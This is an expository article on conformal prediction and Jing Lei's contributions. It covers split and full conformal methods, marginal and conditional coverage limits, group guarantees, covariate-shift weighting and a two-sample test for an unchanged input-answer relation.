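# Jing Lei's conformal prediction work and the case for finite-sample guarantees in machine learning

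## How conformal prediction gives any model an error guarantee (2005 onward)

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single prediction with a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set misses the true answer no more often than a rate the user chooses. If the user accepts one miss in ten, the set (an interval for a number, a list for a category) contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for any model and any process that produced the data, as long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Statisticians call the set a prediction set, the probability that it contains the true answer its coverage, and the accepted error rate the miscoverage level, written α.

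Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues invented conformal prediction in the late 1990s and set it out in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. From 2013 onward, Jing Lei, a professor of statistics at Carnegie Mellon University, brought it into mainstream statistics with Larry Wasserman and other co-authors. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2022), Angelopoulos and Bates credit that group with introducing the subject to thousands of researchers, including themselves.

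### The one assumption

Conformal prediction assumes that the data points are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent data, such as cards dealt from a shuffled deck, where each card changes the odds for the next. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a smaller example: two binary values that come out as (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and as (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. The first value helps predict the second, but swapping them leaves the joint probabilities unchanged. Daily temperatures from January to June are not exchangeable, because the later ones tend to be higher.

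Conformal prediction assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. This is a weak assumption by the usual standards of statistics. It does not require a bell curve or a linear relation, so statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free, and it places no condition on the model. The assumption can fail if the data change after deployment.

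### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The version that most people use, split conformal prediction, dates from a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk and colleagues. It has four steps.

1. Divide the data at random into two parts and train the model on the first part. Call the trained model f.
2. Treat the second part, with n examples, as the calibration set. For each example compute a conformity score, which measures how far the true answer lies from what the model predicted. For numerical answers the usual score is the absolute error, |Y − f(X)|. For a classifier it can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class.
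3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new input X, report every answer whose score is at most q. With absolute errors this is the interval from f(X) − q to f(X) + q.

The proof of coverage is short, and the inside of the model never enters into it. After training, f is a fixed function, and neither the calibration examples nor the new case had any part in making it. If those n + 1 cases are exchangeable, then so are their n + 1 scores. Suppose that no two scores tie. The new score is then equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, with probability 1/(n+1) for each rank. The interval contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no larger than q, which happens exactly when its rank is k or lower. Hence

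P(the interval contains Y) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than one to k, so without ties coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise coverage. The lower bound goes back to Vovk. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2017; published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2018) added the upper bound. It addresses the natural suspicion that the intervals reach 90% only by covering far more than they need to.

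With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.1, k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the half-width is the 90th smallest error and coverage is 90/100, or 90%. If the model predicts journey times and its 90th smallest error is 12 minutes, a prediction of 40 minutes becomes an interval from 28 to 52 minutes. The "+1" in the formula counts the new case. With 100 calibration errors, the 90th smallest would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, which is just short of 90%, so the formula uses the 91st and gives 90.1%.

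If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, so the rule sets q to infinity and the interval is the whole number line. A bounded interval requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples: 9 for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01, and 999,999 for an error rate of one in a million. With fewer examples, the guarantee still holds but is uninformative. A better model does not lower this minimum, which depends only on α.

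The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the user might have drawn, and a real user has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the coverage that a particular calibration set delivers, which Vovk had worked out in 2012. It is a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For the 99 errors above this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky user could well be working at 86%. With 1,000 examples coverage typically lands between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest roughly that number for most purposes. (Coverage is an average over new cases too, and can be poor for particular kinds of input.)

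### Refitting for every candidate answer

Splitting leaves less data for training, because the examples kept for calibration can't be used to fit the model. A model fits the data it trained on better than new data, so its training errors tend to be too small. If we train on all the data and build intervals from those errors, the intervals can cover much less than they should.

Vovk's original method, full conformal prediction, avoids both problems by including the new case in the training data. The true answer for that case is unknown, so for every candidate answer y, the user adds the pair (X, y) to the data, refits the model, computes all the errors and ranks the new case's error among them. If the rank is at most ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where n now counts all the original data points, y stays in the prediction set. When y is the true answer, the new case is one of n + 1 exchangeable points that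 the training treated alike, so the rank argument holds as before. The method requires only that the order of the data not affect the training algorithm's result.

In effect, each candidate is a hypothesis ("the answer is y"), and the prediction set contains the hypotheses that the data do not reject. The full method must refit the model for every candidate at each new input. In one comparison by Lei and colleagues using a linear model, it took more than a thousand times as long as the split method and produced intervals about 1% shorter. Refitting a large neural network for every candidate is infeasible, so the case for using conformal prediction with modern machine learning is in practice a case for the split version.

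### What the simulations found

Lei and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data, where the true relation is known. They set a target of 90% coverage, repeated each experiment 50 times, and compared conformal intervals with the classical interval for linear regression. The classical interval assumes a linear relation and normal errors of constant size. Setting A satisfies those assumptions. In Setting B, the relation is curved and the errors have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite.

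| Data and fitted model | Full conformal (coverage, length) | Split conformal (coverage, length) | Classical (coverage, length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A, 100 observations, 10 inputs, linear regression | 0.904, 3.53 | 0.905, 3.84 | 0.900, 3.48 |
| Setting B, 100 observations, 10 inputs, linear regression | 0.915, 6.59 | 0.898, 7.38 | 0.933, 8.71 |
| Setting A, 500 observations, 490 inputs, linear regression | 0.903, 8.05 | not possible | 0.867, 24.22 |
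| Setting A, 500 observations, 490 inputs, ridge regression | 0.903, 3.35 | 0.907, 3.38 | 1.000, 23.84 |

When its assumptions hold, the classical interval is the shortest, but only by about 1.5% compared with full conformal prediction and 10% compared with split conformal prediction. When they fail, as in Setting B, the classical interval covers the true value more often than its target rate and is about a third longer than the full conformal interval.

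With 490 inputs, linear regression has almost as many coefficients to estimate as observations, and it estimates them badly. The classical interval is three times as long as the conformal one and still misses the target coverage. This row has no split conformal result because half the data, 250 observations, cannot determine 490 coefficients. Full conformal prediction also fell below 0.90 here in Setting B, with coverage of 0.882, but the standard error is 0.015, so a shortfall of this size is consistent with chance over 50 repetitions.

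The last two rows use the same kind of data and the same conformal procedure, and only the model differs. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, cut the interval length from 8.05 to 3.35 without changing coverage. The noise in Setting A is standard normal, so even with exact knowledge of the true relation, a 90% interval could not be shorter than 3.29. Lei and colleagues also tried five other kinds of model, including random forests. Coverage stayed close to 90% throughout, and models with larger prediction errors gave longer intervals. The guarantee therefore holds even for a poor model, but the intervals may be too wide to be useful. They also prove more generally that, under regularity conditions on the noise, the split conformal interval approaches the best possible one if the model approaches the true relation as the data grow.

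### The argument for deploying opaque models

These results support an argument for using models that nobody understands. Its steps are as follows.

1. The model is opaque: nobody can work out from its structure or its training how often it will be wrong.
2. Its errors on held-out data are ordinary numbers, which anybody can compute and rank.
3. The next case is exchangeable with the held-out ones.
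4. Therefore the user can bound the error rate at a chosen α without understanding the model.

The conclusion follows by the rank argument. The proof doesn't use the first premise, which explains why such a proof is useful, since a well-understood model might allow other routes to an error bound. The proof relies mainly on the third premise, a claim about the world in which the model will operate, which no theorem about the calibration step can establish. The conclusion bounds only how often the prediction set misses the true answer, which is a narrower claim than that the model is reliable. It doesn't improve the model's single best guess, and it counts every miss alike, a limitation that risk control, developed by other authors, addresses.

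Angelopoulos and Bates point out that people already use black-box models in high-risk settings such as medical diagnostics, and they offer conformal prediction as a way to rigorously quantify the uncertainty of any pre-trained model. In 2022, their examples of real use included the *Washington Post*'s estimates of uncounted votes on the night of the 2020 US presidential election. They wrote that hospital deployments were still to come.

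In *Uncertainty Quantification with Nonparametric and Black-Box Models*, the preview of a Medallion lecture given in August 2024, Lei treated black-box models as a new kind of object for statisticians to study. Lei called neural networks "quintessential examples" of such models and asked how statisticians can "reliably use them in statistical inferences". The lecture's two problems were how to compare many competing models when several may be good, and how to test whether two samples share the same relation between input and answer. Both grew out of conformal prediction, and neither concerns whether a hospital or a bank should deploy a model.

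Lei states the problem most fully in the monograph *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025), and names it "black-box inference". The problem is how to quantify uncertainty when the data are complex and the algorithm is too intricate to analyse. According to Lei, the common remedy is to randomize after the fact, by splitting, permuting or resampling the data, and to add a mild assumption such as exchangeability. Many of these techniques also rely on stability, meaning that the trained model changes little when one training example changes.

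Stability matters for conformal prediction when one tries to use the data that splitting wastes. Vovk's cross-conformal prediction cuts the data into K folds and uses each fold in turn as the calibration set for a model trained on the rest. For a candidate answer, each fold yields the fraction of its calibration scores that fall below the candidate's score. The method averages these fractions and keeps the candidate if the average is at most 1 − α. Every example helps with both training and calibration, but the folds share training data, so their fractions depend on one another and the usual rank argument no longer applies. An earlier analysis by Vovk and colleagues guaranteed coverage of only about 1 − 2α, which is 80% for a user who wanted 90%.

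Lei proves that coverage approaches 1 − α as the amount of data grows, if two conditions hold. The scores must have a density with an upper bound, so that they don't pile up at single values. The score function must also be stable, meaning that replacing one of the n training examples changes a score by an amount that shrinks faster than n^(−1/2−1/q), where q is the order of the norm in which Lei measures the change. A change of order 1/n, which Lei treats as typical, satisfies this for any q above 2.

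The result is weaker than the split guarantee in two ways. It is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee at a particular sample size. It also requires the model to be stable, and the deployment argument was meant to avoid conditions on the model. Lei verifies stability for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, when the function it minimizes is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Lei acknowledges that strong convexity is unrealistic for deep networks, where one has to assume that it holds near the point where training settles. Anyone who wants a guarantee for an opaque model still has to set calibration data aside.

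### A case from radiotherapy

In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) apply the argument to radiotherapy planning, which involves deciding how much radiation each part of the body will receive. Neural networks can predict the dose map a human planner would produce, but most do not indicate how reliable their predictions are. Existing uncertainty estimates, such as the disagreement among several networks, carry no guarantee about the size of the error. Brodeur and colleagues therefore used split conformal prediction, which requires no knowledge of how the network works.

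The 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, in a dose map are not exchangeable with one another, so their errors can't be counted as millions of separate calibration examples. Patients can reasonably be assumed exchangeable, so each patient may contribute only one score. Brodeur and colleagues tried two scores. The first is the largest error anywhere in the patient's body, and it yields intervals that contain the true dose at every voxel at once, with probability at least 90%. The second is the error that 90% of the patient's voxels do not exceed. It yields a weaker guarantee that, with probability at least 90%, the intervals contain the true dose for at least 90% of a new patient's voxels.

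They trained 16 networks on 200 head-and-neck cancer patients from a public data set. They held back 100 others and split them at random 25 times, each time into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing. With 50 calibration patients, the threshold q is the 46th smallest score. Average coverage was between 89% and 91% in every variant, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points across splits. Under the rank argument, the expected standard deviation for groups this small is about 6 points, so the results were consistent with the theory.

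However, the intervals were wide compared with the networks' average error, which was 2.5 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) on a scale that the study capped at 80. When the score was a patient's largest error, typical intervals were 44 to 56 gray wide, more than half the scale, because one badly predicted voxel is enough to raise that score. With the looser score, they were about 18 gray wide. Setting a separate threshold for each type of region narrowed them further, to 8.6 gray in the tumour target and 15.4 in the organs that the planner tries to spare.

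Brodeur and colleagues concede that intervals this wide may limit clinical use. Part of the problem is that calibration measures error against one reference plan per patient, although several different plans can be acceptable. A planner may sacrifice one of the two parotid glands, which produce saliva, to spare the other, and either choice can be sound. Intervals built voxel by voxel have to allow for both a high dose and a low dose at each gland, so the prediction set also contains plans that give a high dose to both, which no clinician would accept.

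## Right on average, not for each case (2012 onward)

The 90% in a conformal guarantee is an average over all possible cases, so the guarantee can hold even if the prediction sets usually fail for one group. Suppose a model predicts journey times, and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 6 minutes on clear days and 20 minutes in snow. One trip in ten is in snow. Split conformal prediction gives every trip the same margin, here about 12 minutes either way. This margin contains the true time for 95% of trips on clear days but only 45% of trips in snow. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee holds.

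Statisticians call this average *marginal coverage*. *Conditional coverage* requires that, for every input x, the set contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α among cases with that input. In the example, conditional coverage would require margins of about 10 minutes on clear days and 33 minutes in snow. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the ranges for older patients were right more than 95% of the time.

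Lei and Wasserman give a starker example of this failure in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (a 2012 preprint, published in 2014). Let X and Y be independent standard normal variables. Because Y doesn't depend on X, the sensible 90% interval for Y is −1.64 to 1.64 whatever X is. But the smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the pairs (X, Y) is a disc of radius 2.15, and the prediction set for a given X is a vertical slice through it. The slice covers 97% of Y values at X = 0 but only 56% at X = 2, and it is empty when X is above 2.15 or below −2.15. The disc still has the requested 90% marginal coverage, so Lei and Wasserman concluded that such coverage is "not enough to guarantee good prediction bands".

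### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

A stronger guarantee would be 90% coverage at every input, still with no assumptions about the distribution. Lei and Wasserman proved that any method with this guarantee must give sets of unbounded length at every input whose exact value has zero probability, which includes every value of a continuous measurement such as temperature. Vovk published a similar result in 2012.

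The proof changes the distribution in a place where the sample is very unlikely to show the change. It starts with an input x and a neighbourhood around it so small that a new case lands there with probability one in a million. A sample of 1,000 cases misses this neighbourhood 99.9% of the time. The proof then considers a second distribution that matches the first everywhere else but spreads the answers inside the neighbourhood evenly between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000. Covering 90% of those answers takes a set with a length of at least 1.8 million. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input, under every distribution, must therefore produce sets of about that average length at x under the second distribution. But the method has only the sample to work from, and 99.9% of samples contain nothing that distinguishes the two distributions, so the average length at x must be almost as large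 under the first. The range of answers in the second distribution can be made as wide as we like, so the length has no upper limit.

The result rules out a guarantee, but a method can still have good coverage in practice. Answers often vary smoothly with the input, and a method can use that, though its coverage then depends on an assumption about the distribution. The result also does not apply to inputs that recur. If X records only whether it is snowing, snowy calibration cases accumulate, and the user can calibrate on them separately.

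### Calibrating by bin, by class and by local scale

Lei and Wasserman's remedy extends that last idea to continuous inputs. The user divides the inputs into bins and runs conformal prediction in each, using only that bin's calibration cases. Those cases are exchangeable with a new case from the same bin, so the rank argument applies and coverage is at least 1 − α within every bin. Lei and Wasserman tried this on 1,000 artificial observations with one input and ten bins. A band calibrated on all the data covered too often at small inputs and too seldom at large ones. The binned band had the desired coverage throughout, though its total area was larger.

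Binning takes a lot of data. At α = 0.1, a bin with fewer than nine calibration cases gives an unbounded interval. Ten bins on each of five features make 100,000 cells, which would need 900,000 cases even if the cases were spread evenly. Wider bins need fewer cases, but coverage is then averaged over each wide bin and can still be too low for some group within it. Lei and Wasserman proved that if the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input, the binned sets approach the best possible ones as the data grow, at a rate that no other method can beat. That rate is slow: under one common smoothness condition, and ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with one feature and 256 times as much with five. They warned that their bands do not suit problems with many features.

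Calibration can also be done by class instead of by input. In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016), Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman set a separate error level for each class, as Lei had done in a 2014 article on classification. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease. A prediction set that always contains only "healthy" has 99% marginal coverage but misses everyone who is ill. The class-wise method calculates the threshold for "ill" using only the scores of ill calibration patients, and the threshold for "healthy" using only those of healthy ones. The set includes each label whose score is within that label's threshold. With α = 0.05 for "ill", the set includes that label for at least 95% of ill patients. The impossibility result does not apply here because there are finitely many classes and each one recurs in the data.

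This error level requires at least 19 ill patients for calibration, and finding them means testing about 1,900 people. The guarantee limits only how often an ill patient's set omits "ill". A patient whose set contains only "healthy" will want to know the chance of being ill, which the guarantee doesn't give because it also depends on how common the disease is.

Lei and colleagues left the calibration data whole and changed the score. They divided each error by ρ(x), an estimate of the typical error size at input x, and computed the threshold q from the scaled errors. The interval runs from f(x) − ρ(x)q to f(x) + ρ(x)q, so it is wider where the model is usually further off. They tested this on 1,000 points scattered around a sine curve, with noise that grew with the input, and measured coverage and length on 5,000 new points. The fixed-width band covered 89.7% of the new points with an average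 length of 1.247. The scaled band covered 89.9% and was 11% shorter on average, at 1.105. Its coverage also stayed near 90% across all inputs, while the fixed-width band covered too much at small inputs and too little at large ones. The formal guarantee is still marginal, and how evenly coverage spreads across inputs depends on ρ, a second model that can be wrong.

### Is the average a disadvantage?

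The same 2018 paper is less critical of marginal coverage than Lei and Wasserman were in 2012. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may be above the target at some inputs and below it at others, but write that this "should not be viewed as a disadvantage of conformal inference". They reason that an accurate model gives near-optimal intervals, and that the marginal guarantee holds even when the model is poor.

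The two positions are mathematically compatible. In both papers, marginal coverage does not imply conditional coverage, which requires further assumptions. The 2012 paper was about what makes a prediction band good, while the 2018 paper was about what conformal prediction adds to an existing model. A marginal guarantee is a pure gain by the 2018 standard.

But the 2018 reason is incomplete, because the theorem behind it assumes that the noise does not depend on the input. When the noise does vary, the user needs a good estimate of the spread of the errors as well as a good prediction. The journey-time predictions could be exactly right on average in both kinds of weather, and a 12-minute margin would still be too narrow for most trips in snow. This weakens the case for deploying opaque models, because their attraction was that the error bound required no trust in any model, and a user who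 cares about individual cases has to trust one again.

### Guarantees for groups

Coverage for every sizeable group is a stronger guarantee than coverage on average and a weaker one than coverage at every input. Barber and colleagues considered 95% coverage in any group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however one defines it. A crude way to get this is to ask for 99.5% marginal coverage. Misses are then at most 0.5% of all cases, and even if they all fell in one group of 10%, they would be only 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous inputs, no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this in average interval length. If the errors are normal and of constant size, moving from 95% to 99.5% coverage lengthens the intervals by 43%, and heavier tails lengthen them more. Protecting groups as small as 1% takes 99.95% marginal coverage and at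 least 1,999 calibration cases.

The difficulty comes from allowing any group, including arbitrary sets of patients with nothing in common. More is possible if the user names the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues' method computes a margin for each sufficiently large named group and gives a new case the largest margin among the groups it belongs to. How well this works depends on how rich the collection of groups is, which they measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the collection can pick out every possible subset.

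For groups defined as everyone within some distance of a given patient, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one. If this is small relative to the number of data points, the intervals are close to the shortest that a method of this type could give. The crude method is again the best available when the VC dimension is more than about twice the number of data points. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 features, so 24,000 examples would be too few for neighbourhoods in pixel space.

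Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Candès replaced the single threshold q with one that varies with the input. Lee and Ren (2025) review the method, which builds on quantile regression, in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. For 90% coverage, it estimates the 90th percentile of the scores with a function of the input, chosen from a family that the user specifies. If the family consists of weighted sums of group indicators, coverage is at least 1 − α in every group, at the actual sample size. Because the groups may overlap, the method needs far fewer groups than binning needs bins. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define over a million bins but only 40 groups, one for each answer to each question. The guarantee then covers women and people over 65, but not women over 65 unless the user adds them as a group. The family can also describe a set of possible changes in the mix of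 inputs. For more flexible families, the guarantee is only approximate.

Lee and Ren propose a different target that a method can meet exactly. They treat miscoverage as a function of the input and bound its root mean square, rather than its average, over many small neighbourhoods. With an average of 10%, the sets could miss half the time in up to 20% of the neighbourhoods, compared with at most 4% when the root mean square is 10%.

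### Where the shortfall comes from

In *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, Min, Peng and Zou (2026) divide the gap between actual and target coverage at a given input into three parts: error in estimating the score, error from having finitely many calibration cases, and a mismatch between the threshold the method uses and the one this input needs. More data shrinks the first two errors but not the mismatch, which in the journey-time example is the difference between 12 and 33 minutes.

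Some methods, including Lei and colleagues' scaling, reduce the mismatch by building the variation into the score. Others adjust the threshold, for instance by giving more weight to calibration cases near the new input. As with bins, the error bounds for such localized methods worsen quickly as the number of features grows. The bounds for score-based methods have no term that grows this way, but they include the training error of the estimated score, which can be just as hard to reduce. All of these bounds involve unknown constants, so they help in comparing methods but cannot certify the coverage for a particular patient.

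Users can at least look for uneven coverage, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it essential to measure how far a method is from the conditional guarantee. Min and colleagues cite recent work that treats this as a classification task on held-out data. Roughly, one records whether each set contained the answer and trains a classifier to predict this from the input. If the classifier finds inputs where the sets often miss the answer, coverage is uneven. Finding none is weaker evidence that coverage is even, because the impossibility proof relies on regions too small to appear in the data.

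### The luck of the calibration draw

Coverage also varies from one calibration set to another. In the earlier example of 99 cases and a 90% target, it follows the Beta(90, 10) distribution. This is because the share of the population that scores lower than each calibration case is uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 90th smallest of these 99 shares. About 46% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this result to tolerance regions, which Samuel Wilks studied in 1941.

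A marginal guarantee does not by itself keep this variation small, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. A method that returned the whole number line for 90% of data sets and an empty set for the rest would satisfy a 90% guarantee. Split conformal prediction behaves much better. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new proofs that, with high probability, its coverage is close to the target for the calibration set the user has. A user who wants more certainty can pick a larger error as the margin. With 99 errors, taking the 95th smallest instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage for more than 97% of calibration sets, but makes the intervals wider.

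Coverage varies more when the data are divided into bins. A bin with the minimum of nine cases uses its largest error as the margin, and its coverage has a standard deviation of nine percentage points, compared with three for a bin with 99 cases. About 13% of nine-case bins have coverage below 80%. In the earlier example, that is about 13,000 of the 100,000 cells, and the user would not know which ones. Coverage varies less with group methods that pool the data. Duchi shows that quantile regression on held-out data is minimax optimal for group coverage, meaning that no method has a better worst case, but adds that fast methods with valid guarantees still need work.

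### Recht's criticism and Hullman's reply

In early 2024 Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned on a blog whether marginal guarantees are worth having. Jessica Hullman (2024) summarized and answered the criticism in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* Recht argued that people who make decisions need coverage for the case in front of them, which conformal prediction cannot promise. He also complained that researchers prize the guarantee whether or not the sets are useful, pointing out that one can get 95% coverage from two data points. (Under the split conformal rule, those sets would be unbounded.) Finally, he argued that many decisions can be corrected, and that if a doctor can change a treatment that fails, a single prediction with follow-up does nearly as well as a prediction set.

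Hullman accepted the limitations but not the conclusion. The guarantee for an ordinary confidence interval also describes the procedure rather than the particular interval, so the value of both methods depends on how people use them and what they would use instead. A doctor who consults a neural network about a skin condition might otherwise see a fixed number of top labels, with no guarantee. A conformal set can grow when the network is less certain, and it may include a diagnosis that a hurried doctor would have overlooked. Hullman added that Recht seemed to ignore the class-wise and relaxed conditional methods. One reader disputed the point about correction, because the choices left after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than the original ones.

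Recht's objection is strongest when the prediction is about an individual patient. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong prediction sets to expect in a year needs only the average error rate, provided that next year's patients resemble the calibration patients.

In a comment under Hullman's post, researchers described a preregistered randomized trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets. Both kinds of set had the same coverage guarantee, so the benefit presumably came from the varying size of the conformal sets. The trial supports showing people conformal sets, but it is not evidence against Recht's complaint about what the guarantee is worth.

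Another commenter pointed to a risk in the sets that look most certain, those with a single diagnosis. Suppose that a 90% method produces 600 of these sets and 400 longer ones. If the longer sets always contain the right answer, all 100 misses fall among the 600, and a doctor who assumes that each single diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right will be wrong about one in six of those patients. Hullman agreed that single-label sets are a good example of the danger of taking the sets too seriously, and suggested that a system could withhold very small sets.

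## When the data change after calibration (2019 onward)

The argument for deploying an opaque model assumes that the next case is exchangeable with the held-out ones. Suppose a model's prediction sets contain the true answer for 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. If 20% of the calibration cases were hard, coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If half the cases after deployment are hard, coverage falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%. The model is no worse than before on either kind of case, and nobody will notice the fall without collecting true answers for new cases.

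The coverage proof breaks down at the step where the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, rewrote the proof to isolate this step. If we see all n + 1 scores without knowing which one belongs to the new case, exchangeability gives each score the same probability, 1/(n + 1), of being the new one. In the example, the probabilities are no longer equal, because any given hard case in the pool is now four times as likely to be the new one as any given easy case. Hard cases have larger errors, so the new score exceeds the threshold more than 10% of the time.

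### Weighting the calibration errors

Tibshirani and colleagues replaced 1/(n+1) with the correct probabilities for one kind of change, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. Each input x gets a weight w(x), the likelihood ratio, which is its frequency among new cases divided by its frequency among calibration cases. Easy cases get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For a new input x, calibration case i then counts with probability

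p_i = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)).

The threshold q becomes a weighted quantile. To find it, the user adds up the probabilities of the calibration errors, starting with the smallest error, until the total reaches 1 − α. The new case has the remaining probability, w(x) divided by the same sum, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. With the correct weights, coverage is again at least 1 − α at the actual sample size.

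With 80 easy and 20 hard calibration cases, the weights add up to 50 for each kind. A hard new case brings the total to 102.5, so each easy error counts for 0.6% and each hard one for 2.4%. The threshold rises until coverage averages 90% over the new mix, perhaps with 97% for easy cases and 83% for hard ones. A user who can tell the two kinds apart could instead calibrate on each separately without weights, because a change in the mix doesn't alter coverage within a group. Weighting is more useful when the inputs are continuous and form no obvious groups.

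Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, with five input variables. In each of 5,000 trials, they used a quarter of the data to fit a linear regression, a quarter to calibrate and half to test. They simulated a shift by resampling the test cases so that some inputs became more common. The target coverage was 90%.

| Test data and method | Average coverage |
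|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary split conformal | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary split conformal | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, weights estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shift, weights estimated by random forests | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weighting than without a shift, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine the threshold. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. In the example above, it gives 100²/156.25 = 64, so the 100 calibration cases count as 64. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with the sample reduced to its effective size, coverage varied by about the same amount as with weighting.

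### What the weights require

The user rarely knows the weights, but can estimate them without any new answers by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels. The airfoil experiment was a favourable test of this method, with only five variables and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even there, the random forests sometimes gave an input a probability of 1, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. The weights get harder to estimate with more variables, and *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) presents a method that avoids estimating them directly.

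The old and new inputs must also overlap. If some new inputs could never have occurred in the calibration data, no weighting of old errors can represent them. Weak overlap can also make intervals unbounded. At 90% coverage, this happens when a new input has more than 10% of the total weight, including its own. If 100 calibration weights add up to 100, a new input exceeds 10% when its weight is above about 11.

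Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows how the size of the shift affects precision. Normally, four times the calibration data halves the typical deviation between the coverage a particular calibration set delivers and its target. Under covariate shift, this holds only if the average squared weight is finite. The size of the largest possible weight doesn't matter. In the easy-and-hard example the average is 1.5625, which is also the factor that reduces 100 cases to 64. But if the old inputs are standard normal and the new ones have at least twice the variance, the average is infinite. With three times the variance, halving the deviation can take roughly eight times the data.

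Finally, the relation between input and answer must not have changed. If roadworks lengthen journeys in every kind of weather, reweighting old errors by the weather cannot help, because no old error reflects the roadworks.

### Lei's test for an unchanged relation

Lei's main contribution to this problem is a way to check that last condition. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (Hu and Lei, 2024) presents a test of whether two populations have the same distribution of answers given the input. The test requires labelled cases from both the old and the new population. An earlier version, *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020), describes the procedure as follows.

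1. Divide each sample into two parts. On the first parts, train one classifier to tell old cases from new ones by input alone, and another to do so by input and answer together.
2. Use the first classifier to estimate the weights w(x). Use both to estimate a score V(x, y), which is the likelihood of answer y at input x under the old relation divided by its likelihood under the new one.
3. For each new case in the second part, compute its weighted rank U among old cases. Apart from ties, this is the share of the total weight that belongs to old cases with a lower V.
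4. Average the values of U, and reject the hypothesis of an unchanged relation if the average is too far below 1/2.

If the relation is unchanged, the weighted version of the rank argument shows that U is uniform between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2. If it has changed, new cases tend to have answers that were less likely under the old relation, so their V values and ranks tend to be low. The 2020 version compares each of K new cases with its own batch of old cases, which keeps the ranks independent. The test statistic is √(12K) × (1/2 − average U), and it is approximately standard normal when nothing has changed. With 100 new cases and an average U of 0.45, it equals 1.73, just above the cutoff of 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (Chen and Lei, 2024) describes the published test's statistic as an average over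 all pairs of old and new cases instead.

Hu and Lei proved that the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the samples grow, even if V is badly estimated, provided that the weights are accurate enough. If the estimates of V are also accurate, the probability of detecting any fixed change approaches one. In simulations with five inputs, logistic regression and neural networks generally kept false alarms near 5%, but random forests did not in any of the four models tried, because their weights were too inaccurate. Chen and Lei later added a correction that cancels the leading effect of errors in the weights. The corrected test works with estimates that improve more slowly than the usual square-root rate, so it is better suited to flexible machine-learning methods.

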